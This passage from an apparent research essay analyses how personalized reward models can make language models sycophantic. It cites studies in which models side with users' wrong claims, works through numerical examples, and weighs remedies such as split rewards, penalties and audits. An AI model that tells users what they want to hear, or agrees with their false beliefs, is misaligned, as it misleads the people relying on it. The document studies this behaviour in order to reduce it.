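Results from other studies differ on how general the problem is. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly sided with users in Reddit disputes 67.5% of the time without a profile, and that adding a profile increased this rate by 19.5%. All but two of the models it tested lost more than half of their resistance to sycophancy when given a profile.

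By contrast, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports almost no such effect on exam-style questions with known answers. When users stated a wrong opinion, accuracy on philosophy questions fell by 14 points without personal information and by 15 with it. Personal information barely changed how often eight of the nine models agreed with wrong opinions, and it made the ninth agree less often. Personalization did increase emotional validation in open-ended conversations.

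These results are compatible if personal information matters most when a question involves the user's identity, conduct or self-image. The exam questions had little to do with who the user was, while in the Reddit disputes the models had to judge the user's own behaviour.

### Stated beliefs and inferred tastes

The two families of reward model could become sycophantic in different ways. A stated attribute can indicate what a user believes without indicating whether the user wants agreement. For example, a conservative who asks about climate policy may want the strongest case for the other side, but a general-purpose judge with "conservative" in its prompt might still favor a conservative answer.

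Language models readily make a similar assumption about beliefs stated in the prompt. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment on seven model families in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X", which contain no request for agreement, led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

A trained attribute-conditioned reward model has to learn a taste for agreement from the choices of people with the same attributes. This limits the danger when attributes are only weakly related to that taste. In the first population of the example, if a share g of a group gives agreement the large bonus, the group's average bonus is

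1.5g + 0.125(1 − g) = 0.125 + 1.375g

This exceeds the correct answer's lead of 1 only if g is above about 64%. Few groups are likely to reach that level, since 20% of all users have the strong taste. Political misconceptions are a more plausible danger, because most members of a party may share one. The reward model would then favour the false belief for every member, which would also stereotype those who do not hold it.

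A latent-variable model can identify people who strongly prefer responses that agree with them, anywhere in the population. Poddar and colleagues intend the user vector to represent any hidden context that affects a person's choices, such as lived experience or a preferred style. That context could include a wish for approval as well as a preference for brevity.

In the first population, users with a strong taste for agreement choose the false answer that agrees with them 62% of the time, and users with a slight taste choose it 29% of the time. If a new user chooses the false answer once, the probability that they have the strong taste rises from 20% to 35%. After three such choices it is 70%, and the model predicts that the user will prefer the false answer next time. But 30% of the users who make those three choices have only a slight taste for agreement, and a system that acts on the prediction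 will start giving them false answers too.

The reward model may also apply a preference inferred from one subject to others. A user might choose responses that praise a poem, where there is no correct answer, or that agree with true claims. If the vector records only that this user likes agreement, the reward model could also favor responses that agree with the user's mistaken belief about medication. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about pooled training data, in which many valid claims could teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded.

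Nobody would notice this by inspecting the numbers in the vector. A readable profile might reveal it, but probably in innocent-sounding terms such as "appreciates encouragement". A stated belief, by contrast, is visible in the input.

A limited literature search found no study that trains both attribute-conditioned and latent-variable reward models and measures how sycophantic each becomes. Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, for example, measures only accuracy. The claim that one family is more prone to sycophancy is therefore an inference from how the models work.

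### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to personalize style but keep factual judgement the same for everyone. A developer could split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y, user) = accuracy(x, y) + style(x, y, user)

The split is not enough by itself, because agreement with the user helps predict their choices, and the style part will learn it if the training data allow. The developer could prevent this by training the style part only on pairs of answers that make the same claims in different ways. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, but a language model could produce them by rewriting answers. The developer would also need to watch for differences in emphasis, since two answers can contain only true statements and still leave different impressions.

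The accuracy part must also outweigh the style part by a clear margin. In the example, suppose the developer limits the style part's influence on any pair of answers to 0.9, just below the correct answer's lead of 1. The correct answer would always have the higher reward, but after training with β = 5 the language model could still give the false answer 38% of the time. Removing inaccurate answers first and personalizing only among the rest would be safer, if the system can tell which answers are inaccurate. Identifying them is easiest in subjects with checkable answers and hardest in personal advice. A shared accuracy score might also reduce the loss of safety and reasoning that can occur when developers train a reward model on one user's choices.

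Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀))

For the 20% of users with the strong taste for agreement, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the false answer's lead. The language model would then give them the false answer half the time, as it did before training, so the penalty only keeps sycophancy from growing. A penalty of 1.5, equal to the whole bonus, would reduce false answers to about 1%.

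Any such penalty requires detecting both agreement and false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply a belief, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They have not tested their smallest penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants may need to leave out user profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. A latent-variable model could do the equivalent by replacing the user's vector with an average one. This would be easiest for clearly factual questions. However, personal information had little effect on the exam-style questions and affected advice about personal conflicts the most, so a system that withheld profiles only from obviously factual questions might miss most of the problem.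 Withholding profiles could also remove relevant facts, such as a medical condition that changes which advice is correct, and it would not help when the user states the false belief in the prompt.

Users could also have more control. Jain and colleagues suggest showing people which remembered details affected an answer and letting them adjust how much the system personalizes. OpenAI promised more personalization features, including a choice of default personalities, in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If users select a tone, the system has less need to infer it from their choices, but a model with a "supportive" personality can still endorse mistakes unless its designers separate support from agreement.

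Jain and colleagues also suggest detecting sycophancy by comparing a model's answers with and without context. For a reward model, the developer could check where personalization changes which factual claim scores higher. In the first population of the example, this would flag the 20% of users for whom personalization moves the false answer above the correct one. In the second, the pooled model already favours the false answer, so the check would wrongly flag the 40% of users for whom personalization corrects it. The developer therefore also needs an independent judgement of which claim is true.

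An audit based on the validity of claims would provide that judgement. The developer would collect prompts in which users make valid, invalid and contested claims, and write an agreeing and a disagreeing answer to each. The reward model would score both answers with the user's own information, with another user's and with none. A sycophantic model would favour agreement with invalid claims more strongly when it had the user's own information. The audit needs valid claims because a model that disagreed with everyone would otherwise pass. The developer would still need this audit even if the model predicted users' past choices accurately.

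The results would also depend on the grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their grader matched people's judgements on about 92% of examples. But when three language models graded the same answers from the preference datasets, one labelled 42% of them as inappropriate agreement, while the other two labelled 31% and 32%. Using the same grader to compare reward models is safer than relying on any single rate, and people should check the claims on which graders disagree.
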